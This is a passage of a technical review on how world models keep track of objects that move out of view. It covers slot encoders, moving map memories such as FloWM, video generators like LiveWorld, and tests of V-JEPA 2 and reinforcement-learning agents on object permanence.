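In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether cleaner slots lead to better plans. They saved a slot encoder at several points in its training and built a world model on each version, leaving the dynamics model and planner unchanged. In PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, planning success rose with how well the slots separated the objects (r = 0.96) and how closely they matched the objects' outlines (r = 0.94). Once the slots were good, further improvement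 added little, and in a cube-moving task success levelled off early.

These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because a later version of an encoder has had more training and may have improved in other ways that also help planning. A robustness test also gave only limited evidence for slots. When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their slot model held up best, but a model without slots that used similar pretrained image features was nearly as robust.

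*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) gives stronger evidence that slots help planning than that each slot must describe only one object. Its model learns slots and a summary of the whole scene together. Across four tasks, planning succeeded an average of 92.9% of the time with the slots and 83.1% with the scene summary. Both came from the same encoder, so this comparison isolates the benefit of slots better than one between separately trained models. But when Donninelli and Panizon removed the part of training that keeps each slot on similar content, the slots overlapped more and success on PushT barely changed, from 98.3% to 97.0% in single training runs. Even the slot that followed the pusher carried a lot of information about the block's position.

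Their results also suggest a possible reason for the trouble Ferraro and colleagues found. A version of GOLeWM trained to reconstruct images, as DLPWM is, succeeded on 63.9% of cube tasks, compared with 92.0% for the full model. This training rewards a slot for helping to reconstruct the image, which it can still do well when it absorbs part of a nearby arm.

GOLeWM would need a memory to handle the warehouse. It encodes each image separately and starts every plan from the current image alone, so the plan would omit a colleague behind the shelf. Donninelli and Panizon name hidden objects and changing identities as a next step.

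## The view that the unseen region should keep moving in memory

A colleague walking behind a shelf keeps moving when the robot can't see them. A memory made of past views shows only where the colleague was, so a later part of the network has to work out what has happened since. Some researchers argue that the memory should do this itself by keeping a map of the whole building, including the places the robot can't see, and updating the expected position of everything on it at every step.

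People walk in much the same way on camera and off it, so a rule that a network learns from visible people should also work for hidden ones. A map also stores observations by location, so a look at cell 2 revises whatever the memory holds for that cell, including a colleague who turns out not to be there. A searchable store can miss this correction, because a query for the colleague puts almost no weight on a picture of an empty aisle. The map can also update the positions of moving things without first dividing the scene into individuals.

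### Maps whose contents stay put

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2017), in *Neural Map*, built an early map memory for reinforcement learning. It is a grid of vectors, one for each place. At each step the agent computes a new vector w from what it sees and what it remembers, and writes it into the cell where it is standing:

$$M_{t+1}^{(a,b)} = \begin{cases} w_{t+1} & \text{if } (a,b) \text{ is the agent's position} \\ M_t^{(a,b)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

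To read the map, one network summarises the whole grid, and an attention lookup finds the cells that best match a query.

Neural Map was tested in random mazes where a coloured marker near the start indicates which of two goals the agent has to find. On 1,000 mazes kept out of training, an LSTM agent reached the right goal 57.4% of the time, an agent that attended to its last 32 observations 83.4%, and Neural Map 91.7%. Adding a GRU-style gate to the map's write operation raised this to 96.4%. In the largest mazes, where the agent has to remember the marker for longer, the gated map scored 94.0% and the LSTM 47.5%.

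Everything the agent had to remember in those mazes stood still. The second line of the equation copies every other cell unchanged, so a colleague who walks away stays on the map at their old position. *EgoMap* (Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) projects what the camera sees onto a top-down map and shifts that map as the agent moves. The shift accounts only for the agent's own motion, not for a colleague's.

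### Why a moving object leaves a trail

Keller (2025), in *Flow Equivariant Recurrent Neural Networks*, shows what goes wrong when the contents of a memory stay put, using the simplest possible recurrent map:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + f_t$$

Here f is the current image and h is the memory. A person who stands still adds to the same spot in memory at every step and produces one growing bump, while a person who walks adds to a different spot each time and leaves a row of small bumps. The row is not a moved copy of the single bump, so a network that has learned to interpret the bump has to learn the row separately.

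The property this memory lacks is *equivariance*. A network is equivariant to a transformation if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way. A convolutional network, for example, responds to a shifted photograph with shifted features. A *flow*, written ψ, is a transformation that continues over time, such as a drift of one cell per step. A model Φ is flow equivariant if

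$$\Phi(\psi \cdot f) = \psi \cdot \Phi(f),$$

so that a drifting video produces a memory that drifts with it. Keller proves that recurrent networks built from convolutions generally lack this property, even though they handle a fixed shift of the whole video correctly.

His remedy is to let the memory travel with the object. The network doesn't know the object's speed in advance, so it keeps several copies of the memory, called *velocity channels*, and each one slides at its own constant velocity ν. A colleague walking right at one cell per step stands still relative to the channel that slides right at that speed, and all the sightings land on the same spot in that channel. The channels share their weights. If the whole scene starts to drift at velocity ν̂, then

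$$m'_t(\nu) = \psi_{t-1}(\hat\nu)\, m_t(\nu-\hat\nu),$$

where m_t(ν) is what the channel with velocity ν holds at step t without the drift, and m′_t(ν) is what it holds with the drift. The shift covers t − 1 steps because the newest image in the memory at that point is the one from step t − 1. In words, the memory has the same contents as before, moved along by the drift and transferred to the channel for the new speed. Whatever the network has learned about people standing still then also applies to people walking at any speed in its set.

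### How the map moves

Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Equivariant World Models*, adapt this to an agent with a limited view. At each step, their model, FloWM, updates every velocity channel of its map:

$$h_{t+1}(\nu) = T_{a_t}^{-1}\,\psi_1(\nu)\cdot U\big[h_t(\nu);\,E[f_t,h_t](\nu)\big]$$

The calculation runs from the inside out. An encoder E combines the current image with the part of the map that lies in view. U then writes the encoder's output o into the map, but only inside the field of view:

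$$U^{(x,y)} = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,h^{(x,y)} + \alpha\, o^{(x,y)} & \text{in view} \\ h^{(x,y)} & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

The network computes the gate α, a number between 0 and 1, for each cell. Next, ψ₁(ν) shifts the whole channel, including the unseen part, by one step at the channel's own velocity. Finally, T⁻¹ cancels the viewing agent's own motion. If the robot drives forward one cell, the map moves back one cell, and if it turns left, the map turns right. A shelf therefore stays in the correct place relative to the robot.

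A decoder reads the cells now in view and predicts the next image. In training on 3D scenes, the model receives 50 images and must predict the next 90 from the agent's actions. Predicting that an object will re-enter view in the wrong place counts as an error, so training can teach the model to track hidden objects without any reward. Without its velocity channels, the model is equivalent to a variant of Neural Map that keeps the agent at the centre of the map.

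### An object that leaves view at one cell per step

Suppose the robot stands still at the left end of a row of eight cells and sees cells 1 to 3. A colleague walks right at one cell per step. The map has three velocity channels: one slides left, one stays still and one slides right. The gate is fixed at ½, so each visible cell keeps half of its old value, and a sighting adds ½. Values that slide past the end of the row are discarded. The table shows each channel just after the write.

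| Step | Colleague | Left channel | Still channel | Right channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 2, seen | ½ in cell 2 | ½ in cell 2 | ½ in cell 2 |
| 2 | cell 3, seen | ¼ in cell 1, ½ in cell 3 | ¼ in cell 2, ½ in cell 3 | ¾ in cell 3 |
| 3 | cell 4, hidden | ¼ in cell 2 | ⅛ in cell 2, ¼ in cell 3 | ¾ in cell 4 |
| 4 | cell 5, hidden | ⅛ in cell 1 | 1/16 in cell 2, ⅛ in cell 3 | ¾ in cell 5 |
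| 5 | cell 6, hidden | empty | 1/32 in cell 2, 1/16 in cell 3 | ¾ in cell 6 |

At step 2 the right channel holds both sightings in one cell, while the other two channels hold a trail like Keller's. From step 3 on, the three cells in the camera's view are empty, and each look halves whatever the left and still channels hold there. The ¾ in the right channel moves with the colleague outside the view, so it isn't halved. It would still be ¾ after a hundred steps in a longer row.

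If the robot follows at one cell per step, every channel also shifts one cell to the left at each step. In the right channel, this cancels the channel's own shift, so the colleague stays the same distance ahead. If the robot had turned away immediately after step 2, it would not have seen the empty view that weakened the left and still channels, and the map would hold three possible positions.

Memory use grows with the number of velocity channels. Covering every whole-number velocity from −m to m cells per step along each axis takes (2m + 1)² channels, which is 25 for m = 2 and 121 for m = 5. For its 3D test, FloWM used only five, one for standing still and one for each of four directions. With 256 numbers per cell in each channel on a 32 × 32 grid, the five channels hold about 1.3 million numbers, but this total stays the same however long the agent runs.

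### What the moving map achieved

The 3D test takes place in Block World, a simulated room of 15 × 15 cells. Six to ten coloured blocks glide at up to one cell per step and bounce off the walls, while the agent turns, moves forward or waits. After receiving 70 real images, each model predicted up to 210 more from the agent's actions. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over all predicted images. The last column gives results for a version of the test in which the blocks stood still.

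| Model | Moving blocks, 70 images | Moving blocks, 210 images | Still blocks, 210 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM | 0.0006 | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| FloWM without velocity channels | 0.0076 | 0.0096 | 0.0006 |
| FloWM without velocity channels or self-motion shift | 0.0096 | 0.0126 | 0.0158 |
| Video diffusion | 0.0118 | 0.0217 | 0.0211 |
| Video diffusion with a recurrent memory | 0.0226 | 0.0226 | 0.0080 |
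| Dreamer's recurrent state-space model | 0.0164 | 0.0165 | – |

In the main comparison, FloWM's error is 0.0015, against 0.0217 for video diffusion and 0.0165 for Dreamer's model. But the diffusion model does about as badly when nothing moves. It generates each stretch of video from a sliding window of recent images, so it loses whatever has left that window, moving or not. Its error is high because it fails to retain what it saw, which is not particular evidence for a map that moves.

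FloWM's own variants provide the better evidence. Removing the velocity channels raised the error more than sixfold when the blocks moved and slightly lowered it when they stood still. Adding a recurrent memory to video diffusion helped with still blocks, but the error almost tripled when the blocks moved. We would expect both results if these models could keep a hidden block in memory but not update its position.

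A simpler test, with handwritten digits drifting across a flat canvas, shows how much it matters to shift the model's memory to correct for the agent's own motion. Across 150 predicted images, the full FloWM model's error was 0.0018. It rose to 0.033 without velocity channels and to 0.132 without the shift. Giving a plain recurrent network the agent's actions as an extra input did not help much. Its error was still 0.136, so it failed to learn the shift that FloWM has built in.

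Lillemark and colleagues also trained small networks to read the positions of the blocks, including hidden ones, from each model's internal state. The networks succeeded 96% of the time with FloWM and less than 1% with the two diffusion models. The diffusion models may still have encoded position, since their internal layers follow the layout of the image and a small network may not be able to convert that into places in a room. But any position information in those layers was much harder to use.

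A planner used each model to find a route to the red block, to test whether the map helps an agent act. At every step it tried all 64 sequences of three actions and chose the one whose predicted images contained the most red. The best position was two cells from the block. Over eight episodes, agents using FloWM missed that distance by an average of 0.25 cells, compared with 4.14 for video diffusion and 6.22 for Dreamer's model. The diffusion models often predicted a red block that wasn't there, and the agents steered towards it. Eight episodes of a simple search task are little evidence, and no agent learned a policy from the map.

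FloWM did this with about 13 million parameters, compared with 95 million for the video diffusion model and 400 million for Dreamer's model. Training FloWM took about 1.75 times as much computation as training the diffusion model, partly because FloWM has to process images in order.

### People who turn, and other limits

In both test worlds, a couple of sightings are enough to predict an object's whole future path, but a colleague can stop, turn round or take another aisle. If someone changes velocity with probability 0.05 at each step, the chance that they have kept their original velocity for 25 steps, and so are still where its channel predicts, is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. Lillemark and colleagues describe predictable motion as a first step and list a fixed set of velocities, rigid motion and known actions among their model's limits.

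Block World partly answers this objection, since its hidden blocks change direction when they reach a wall. FloWM's update rule moves a hidden block in a straight line, which would take it past the wall on the map. The trained encoder or decoder must be correcting for this, perhaps by treating a block three cells beyond the wall as one that has bounced and moved three cells back. This works because the wall determines the bounce, so no such correction exists for someone who turns back for a forgotten scanner.

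A fuller reply is to let the contents move between channels. If P(v | v′) is the probability that a person who was moving at velocity v′ now moves at v, the exact belief about their position x and velocity is

$$b_{t+1}(x,v) \;\propto\; O(o \mid x)\sum_{v'} P(v \mid v')\; b_t(x-v,\,v').$$

FloWM already has counterparts to most of this equation. Sliding the channels supplies the shift from x − v to x, and the gated write can serve as the observation factor O. It has no counterpart to P(v | v′). Lillemark et al. note that a convolution across the velocity channels could let the 2D version model acceleration, but they left it out because the digits never change speed. With this convolution, the map could spread its weight over the places a colleague might have reached. The spread could also depend on the surroundings, since the packing bench and the blocked aisle are in neighbouring cells of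 the same map.

Even then, such a map would lose some of the belief state. Suppose it holds a weight of ½ at each exit of the shelf. This could mean that one colleague is at one of the two exits, or that there are two colleagues, one for each exit, and each has an even chance of being there. Seeing a colleague at the left exit makes the right one safe only in the first case. Particles preserve the difference because each one describes a complete scene.

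Writing only inside the field of view can also cause errors in a warehouse. FloWM treats the field of view as a fixed wedge on the floor plan. A shelf inside the wedge hides the cells behind it, so an update from an unchanged image of the shelf could erase a colleague whom the map should preserve. The network computes the gate separately for each cell, so it could learn to keep the gate closed behind shelves, but training in an open room with a few blocks provides few examples of hidden cells.

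Finally, FloWM needs the viewing agent's exact motion. In Block World, every move is one cell and every turn is 90°. A real robot that turns 88° when its map turns 90° misplaces a colleague ten metres away by about 35 cm, and ten such errors in the same direction add up to about 3.5 metres. Robots usually measure their own motion, and EgoMap used these measurements to shift its map. When shelves come back into view, the model can use them to detect the remaining error, but it must have learned to correct the rest of the map as well.

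FloWM's 3D model is not guaranteed to be flow equivariant. The proof requires an encoder that turns movement in the scene into the same movement on the map and writes the same thing to every channel, and the 3D encoder has neither property built in. After training, though, moving a block changed its decoded position by nearly the right amount, with an average error of 0.22 grid units, compared with 6.96 before training and 2.36 for video diffusion.

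### Video systems that keep hidden things going

Several video models from 2026 were built for the same purpose in realistic scenes. They generate video along a camera path the user chooses, and they differ in how they handle a person or object while the camera points elsewhere.

*LiveWorld* (Duan, Xia et al., 2026) simulates out-of-sight content separately. It stores the static background as a cloud of 3D points. When it detects an object that can move, such as a dog, it places a virtual camera called a monitor at that spot. While the main camera is away, a video model generates what the monitor would show, and the system converts the moving objects into 3D points. When the main camera returns, the system renders the background and the updated objects together.

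They tested LiveWorld on 400 sequences of 260 frames, in which the camera leaves a scene and comes back. A script specifies what should happen while the camera is away, and a vision-language model checks whether the returning view matches it. At the first return to the original viewpoint, LiveWorld passed 59% of these checks and the best competing system passed 20%. At the second, the figures were 55% and 15%. Without the separate simulation, LiveWorld passed only 19% and 14%, so the simulation accounts for nearly all of the gain.

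Human judges gave a lower estimate on a harder test with two hidden events at once, finding both events correct in 26% of cases, compared with none when the simulation was off. The system also runs at most three monitors and drops the one farthest from the main camera, so in a warehouse it could lose track of a colleague at the far end. Events under different monitors can't affect each other, so two colleagues in separate monitored scenes would never meet in the simulation.

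*WorldCraft* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a user set a path that an object keeps following while it is out of view. The user clicks on the object in the first frame and sketches where it should go. WorldCraft then estimates the object's depth, fixes the path in space, and recalculates where the path falls in the image as the camera moves.

Supplying the new position was not enough, because the underlying model also attends to memories of earlier frames, which show the object where it was before it left view. When the camera returns, these memories shift the object back towards its old position. WorldCraft therefore masks the frames from just before the exit if they show nearly the same view as the current one, and keeps the rest as a guide to appearance.

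In 50 test videos, the object stayed invisible for four consecutive chunks of generated video. Masking the stale frames cut the returning object's distance from its specified position from 48.2 to 35.1 pixels and raised its similarity to its earlier appearance from 0.62 to 0.72. The model received the same path with and without masking, so the stale frames alone account for the difference. This is direct evidence for the complaint against stores of past views, because old frames made the results worse even when the model had the correct position. The training data contained no example of a controlled object moving while fully out of view.

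*World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses a single video model to generate the main view together with one or more panoramic streams, which are 360° videos from chosen positions. Frames that depict the same moment share a time label, and the streams attend to one another. When the main view turns back towards a pedestrian, the model can draw on the part of the panorama where that pedestrian kept walking. The panoramas have a lower resolution because they only need to preserve where things are, and four sharp stills from the starting panorama supply the detail.

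Choi and colleagues also measure hidden motion in metres, where earlier benchmarks asked a vision-language model whether the result looked natural. Their score OOV-F (OOV stands for "out of view") is the share of objects that leave and return as they do in the real recording. For each object that does return, let d be its displacement in 3D between the last frame before it leaves and the first frame after it comes back, and let g be a reference displacement. The object then scores

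$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{d\cdot g}{\max(|d|,|g|)^2}\right).$$

If a pedestrian should have moved six metres to the left, a generated pedestrian who does so scores 1. One who moves three or twelve metres to the left scores 0.5, and one who stays put or moves right scores 0. OOV-D_gt uses the true motion as the reference, while OOV-D_self uses the object's motion before it left view, so OOV-D_self penalises a pedestrian who correctly turns back.

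The table compares versions of the system on simulated street scenes.

| Version | Returns (OOV-F) | Agreement with true motion | Agreement with earlier motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panoramic stream | 0.674 | 0.387 | 0.430 |
| One panoramic stream | 0.580 | 0.531 | 0.526 |
| Two panoramic streams | 0.722 | 0.528 | 0.457 |

With one panoramic stream, fewer objects returned than with none, but those that did were closer to their correct positions. Multiplying the first two scores gives a rough average over all the objects that should have returned, counting each missing one as zero. The result is 0.26 without a panorama, 0.31 with one and 0.38 with two. The advantage of a single panorama is therefore smaller than it appears from the agreement scores alone. The system also needs a real panorama to start from, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't cover a whole world.

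### A consistent world is not an accurate belief

The tests of all three video systems specified the hidden motion, using a script for LiveWorld, a sketched path for WorldCraft, and text prompts in the World Observer benchmark. The scores therefore measure how well each system carries out a motion it is given. The warehouse robot has a different problem, because nobody tells it which way the colleague went.

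Choi and colleagues argue that inference about unseen motion grows less certain as the hidden interval gets longer, and they offer the panorama as a way to keep the region observable. For a simulated street this makes sense, since what the model generates there is what happens. For a real warehouse it doesn't, because the panorama is itself an inference. Let x be the colleague's real position and g the generated view of the space behind the shelf. The model computes g from the robot's past observations and actions, along with random numbers that have nothing to do with the colleague. So

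$$\Pr(x \mid \text{past}, g) = \Pr(x \mid \text{past}),$$

and looking at the generated view adds no evidence.

It can even make the robot's decisions worse. Suppose people behind this shelf go left 70% of the time, and a perfect generator shows them going left in 70% of its videos. A robot that relies on a single video will be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If it always expected the colleague on the left, it would be right 70% of the time. Every video may be consistent in who emerges, what they are wearing and when, but 42% of the time the video will show the wrong exit.

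One of LiveWorld's measures tests consistency but could easily be mistaken for a test of accuracy. Its dogs and pedestrians are invented, so no recording exists of their true movements. Duan and colleagues instead compared the dogs and pedestrians in the returning view with the monitors' own predictions. The distance was 0.07 for LiveWorld and 2.11 for the best competitor. This shows that LiveWorld's main view agrees with its hidden simulation, but a system could score perfectly on this measure and still put every real person in the wrong place.

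The blocks in Block World obey fixed rules and have only one possible future, so FloWM's consistent map of the hidden blocks is also accurate. Its 96% score therefore measures how well it predicts their actual positions. No map could reach that score for people who choose at random between two exits.

The best reply is to generate many futures instead of one. The share of futures in which the colleague leaves by a given exit estimates the probability of that exit. The generator then takes the place of the prediction step in the exact belief update. When a new image arrives, the robot can give less weight to the futures it contradicts, as Structured World Belief does with its particles. A camera behind the shelf could also supply real images to a panoramic stream, but the colleague would then no longer be hidden from the system.

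Imagined worlds are also useful for training, even if they don't match where any real colleague went. Agents such as Dreamer learn their policies from generated sequences. If people vanish from those sequences whenever they step behind a shelf, the robot can learn to pass the exits at full speed, but it can learn to slow down if they keep walking and come out as often as real people do.

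## Whether permanence is learned without being built in

Object files and moving maps are designed to keep hidden objects in memory. Many researchers would rather train a large general model to predict video or earn reward, and they expect it to learn object permanence as a result. A person who walks behind a shelf usually walks out again, so a model that keeps no record of them will predict the wrong images. Garrido and colleagues argued in 2025 that an understanding of everyday physics emerges from training on ordinary video.

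Others doubt that models will learn permanence without it being built in. Traub and colleagues point out that infants show knowledge of object permanence from two months of age, while deep-learning systems still largely fail at it, so their own model has a gate for each object. Another group keeps the general architecture but adds many scenes to the training data in which something disappears and comes back.

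If ordinary training is enough to teach object permanence, a model trained on a lot of video should keep representing an object after it is hidden, without further help. If it is not enough, the representation should fade soon after the object leaves view, however well the model handles visible objects, and adding the right structure or data should restore it.

### Surprise as a test

In a method called violation of expectation, psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one, such as an object passing through a solid barrier. If infants look longer at the impossible event, they probably expected something else. Video models can be tested the same way, with prediction error in place of looking time. The IntPhys benchmark from 2019 pairs possible and impossible videos, and a model gets a pair right if its error is higher for the impossible one, so guessing scores 50%.

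Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, ran the benchmark on V-JEPA 2, a general video model from Meta, which scored 84.2%. But prediction error can rise for reasons unrelated to hidden objects. On three collections of magic tricks, the model's error followed the amount of movement in the picture rather than the moments human viewers rated as surprising. Xie and Alanwar therefore built a test based directly on the model's prediction for the hidden region.

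### Two worlds that differ only out of sight

V-JEPA 2 has an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns small patches of video, each spanning two frames (0.27 seconds), into feature vectors. The predictor takes the vectors for the visible patches and predicts those for the missing patches.

Xie and Alanwar rendered clips of a ball moving along a row, with up to four other shapes moving above it. Each scene has two versions, identical up to a chosen frame. After that frame the ball carries on in one version and vanishes in the other, so the versions differ only in the strip along the ball's path. The encoder receives the clip without that strip from the chosen frame on, and the predictor fills it in. Call its prediction ẑ. The encoder also processes each complete version, strip included, which gives two reference answers, z_present and z_absent. The relative distance to the two is

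$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1},$$

where the bars add up absolute differences. If e is above zero, the prediction is closer to the world with the ball, and the scene counts as "present". The score at each moment is the fraction of 60 scenes that count as present.

A score of 0.5 is not what a model without memory would get. Such a model would fill the strip with background, which resembles the world without the ball. So Xie and Alanwar ran a control with the same missing strip and no ball at any point. They also scored a simple copy of the last visible features, which is what a model would predict if it just froze its last view. These are the scores for the middle of the three model sizes:

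| Seconds since last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball, never drawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball, copy of last view | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Stationary ball, never drawn | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Stationary ball, copy of last view | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

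The predictor loses a moving ball within one step (0.27 seconds), and the smaller and larger models perform similarly. The predictor keeps a stationary ball in some scenes, but less often than a frozen view would.

"Loses" describes the decision, which changes more sharply than e does. Between the first two moments, e falls only from +0.014 to −0.030, while the control is at −0.094. Some trace of the ball remains in the prediction for at least three seconds, but it is too weak for the comparison to favour "present".

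### Where the ball gets lost

A simple classifier reading the encoder's features detects the ball with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball is only four pixels in radius. The ball is visible in those clips, so this result shows that the encoder can represent the ball but doesn't test its memory. A test with an opaque box comes closer. After the box closes over the ball and moves on, a classifier reading the box's features can still identify whether the ball is inside, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 for 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so the features of the closed box can draw on earlier frames that show the ball going in.

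The predictor has access to the same features but barely uses them. When the box opens after half a second, the classifier trained on the encoder's features finds the ball in the predictor's output in 2% of scenes, and in none after longer delays. A classifier trained on the predictor's output can still separate these scenes from the controls almost perfectly. So the output contains information about the ball, but not in the form the encoder uses to represent a ball's presence.

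So the predictor causes the failure in these rendered scenes. With real hands, however, the encoder has already lost most of the information. When a hand closes over a coin, a classifier's accuracy on the encoder's features drops from 0.75–0.89 to 0.56–0.59, which is close to guessing.

### What the model practised filling in

V-JEPA 2's training hides a block of the picture in every frame, and about 90% overall. The main test hides only one strip. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surroundings, the middle-sized model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. The other two models still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

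They suggest that a predictor with visible surroundings fills a gap using the area around it at the same instant, which here is mostly background. Consistent with this, showing the ball again in the last four frames raised the score only in the adjacent step, from 0.00 to 0.15. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, it is a problem for the warehouse robot, whose camera has a clear view of everything around the shelf.

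Further training changed what the predictor retained, depending on the masks. After 16,000 more steps with blocks hidden in every frame, the smallest model followed a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but mostly lost a stationary one. After training on a mixture of masks that included blocks hidden only from some moment onwards, the model kept track of a stationary ball to the end of the clip, but when the ball had been moving, 82% of its predictions after 0.8 seconds placed the ball where it was last seen. Neither result required a new architecture, which counts against the claim that permanence needs special structure. But the released model had already trained on a great deal of video without acquiring either ability reliably.

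### Three thousand steps of boxes

Brief training on specially made scenes had the largest effect. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The score for a ball in a moving box rose from 0.05 to 1.00 and stayed there when the ball was hidden for up to 2.93 seconds. Both controls, a box that never held a ball and a ball that left the picture, scored 0.00. The perfect score is unsurprising because the training and test scenes came from the same renderer. With natural video backgrounds, the score was 0.85 to 0.97.

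The predictor learned something closer to a fixed assumption than to an estimate it could revise. When Xie and Alanwar ended the clip in the earlier moving-ball test with a view of the empty strip, the box-trained predictor still placed the ball in the strip in 65% to 100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. A robot that made the same error would keep predicting that a colleague was behind a shelf after its camera showed nobody there.

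When first trained on real hands, the predictor apparently learned a cruder rule, that a hand which once held a coin will show one again. Its training clips showed either a coin in the closing hand or no coin at all, and it predicted a coin in every test clip in which somebody had taken the coin away before the hand closed. Adding clips of removed coins and also training the encoder eliminated the error, although only three of the eight held-out events in the main test included a removal.

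### A better score without a better memory

The box training also raised the IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. To check whether the masks that teach containment caused this gain, Xie and Alanwar trained three more versions on the same renderer without them. Objects moved normally in the first version, and nothing moved in the second. In the third, every object jumped to a random position in every frame, so only the background persisted. The table gives scores under two of the benchmark's rules, one with a fixed context of two frames and one that takes the lowest error over several context lengths.

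| Extra training | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest error | Moving ball "present" at 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 |
| Objects move | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 |

With two frames, the first two kinds of training earn almost the same benchmark score, but only one of the resulting predictors keeps track of a moving ball. None of the three reliably keeps track of a ball in a closed box. The predictor trained on boxes does, but it scores 93.3%, slightly below the predictors trained on moving and on motionless objects. The models that best understood coins in real hands had the lowest scores, at 27% and 31%. Xie and Alanwar therefore conclude that, for these models, benchmark accuracy does not track the belief.

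In the same table, training on objects that jump at random raised the score for a moving ball from 0.03 to 0.58, even though such training cannot teach persistence. Part of any improvement on their test may therefore come from familiarity with the renderer rather than from learning persistence.

The results also do not extend to every predictor built on V-JEPA 2. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, the version intended for planning, which predicts the effects of a robot's actions. Apart from the hands, they also tested no video of real objects passing behind real obstacles.

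They also tested a different kind of model, Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which generates video piece by piece from the past alone. It predicted that a ball would reappear when a stationary box opened after two seconds. It also rated a ball as more likely to appear in a moving box that had held one than in a box that never had, so at first it seemed to retain information about where the ball was. But it rated the ball as at least as likely to appear when the ball had rolled out of the picture just as the box closed, so it was predicting a ball somewhere in the scene, not in that particular box.

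### Training a generator on disappearances

The largest attempt to teach permanence through data is WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence). Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, wrote 150 programs that each generate endless variations of one animated scene. In the ninety that concern permanence, objects pass behind screens or through tunnels, a moving screen covers stationary objects, or a container hides something and then moves. In one scene, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and each must reopen with its own object inside. The other sixty concern solidity, such as whether a ball stops at a hole too small for it.

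The training corpus has 10,000 five-second clips from each program, 1.5 million in total. A model receives the first half of a clip with a text prompt and has to generate the second half, which contains the key event. Zhang and colleagues trained a general video model, Cosmos3-Nano, for one pass over the corpus, called the result PWM-WROP, and compared it with 13 other systems on a test of 300 clips.

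Twenty people watched pairs of generated endings without knowing which system had made each one, and chose the better ending. Zhang and colleagues used the 361 judgments to calculate ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. PWM-WROP came third with 1,680, behind two commercial systems tied at 1,724. The next-best system that also continues the given clip scored 1,457, a gap that corresponds to PWM-WROP winning about 78% of direct comparisons between the two. PWM-WROP's output had a much lower resolution than that of its rivals, so sharper pictures can't explain its lead.

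Its strengths match its training less closely than this suggests. It ranked first at revealing still objects behind a moving screen and third in the other two permanence categories, but eighth at collisions. These ranks are rough because each category had only 36 to 96 comparisons among 14 systems, or about 5 to 14 per system.

The ratings show that people liked the trained model's endings, but they don't isolate permanence, because raters judged object persistence together with how well the clip matched the prompt and how natural the motion looked. Seven of the rivals were editing systems that repaint the input frame by frame, so they can't show what happens next. More importantly, nobody rated Cosmos3-Nano before its training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The exam also uses the same 150 programs as the corpus, so a model could do well by learning how each kind of scene ends.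 An exam on scene types held back from training would show whether it had learned something more general.

### Agents that have to go and look

A model can represent a hidden object without an agent ever acting on that representation. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that benchmarks can detect separate object skills but not whether a system combines them.

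Animal-AI, first released in 2019, tests agents' behavior in a simulated arena, using experiments adapted from animal research. An agent sees the arena from its own position and must reach a ball to earn a reward. Children easily beat the entries to its first competition. *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites one task that 42% of the children and none of the AI agents solved, but cautions that the children had years of experience with real objects, while the agents had experience only in a small virtual world.

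Later tests used two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly from reward, and Dreamer-v3, which also learns a world model. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) trained both for 25 million steps on a course of Animal-AI tasks. Dreamer-v3's results would have placed it 25th of 64 in the original competition, and PPO's would have placed it 61st, one place below an agent that acted at random.

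*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the most careful comparison. It uses O-PIAAGETS, a set of Animal-AI tasks built to test object permanence. In the cup task, the ball drops behind one of three walls. In the hole task, it drops into one of up to twelve holes. In the rolling task, which comes from experiments with chicks, it rolls behind a wall to one side. Each task has a control version in which the ball stays visible. Another baseline is a rule-following agent that approaches any ball it sees and steers around walls but remembers nothing. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent passed.

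| Agent | Cups, visible / hidden | Holes, visible / hidden | Rolling, visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.5 / 6.7 | 8.7 / 3.3 | 7.2 / 3.1 |
| Rules without memory | 41.8 / 11.5 | 58.0 / 3.9 | 68.4 / 48 |
| PPO, trained on visible versions | 6.5 / 0.3 | 36.7 / 0.0 | 12.5 / 1.6 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on visible versions | 1.2 / 0.0 | 70.4 / 5.7 | 40.6 / 21.4 |
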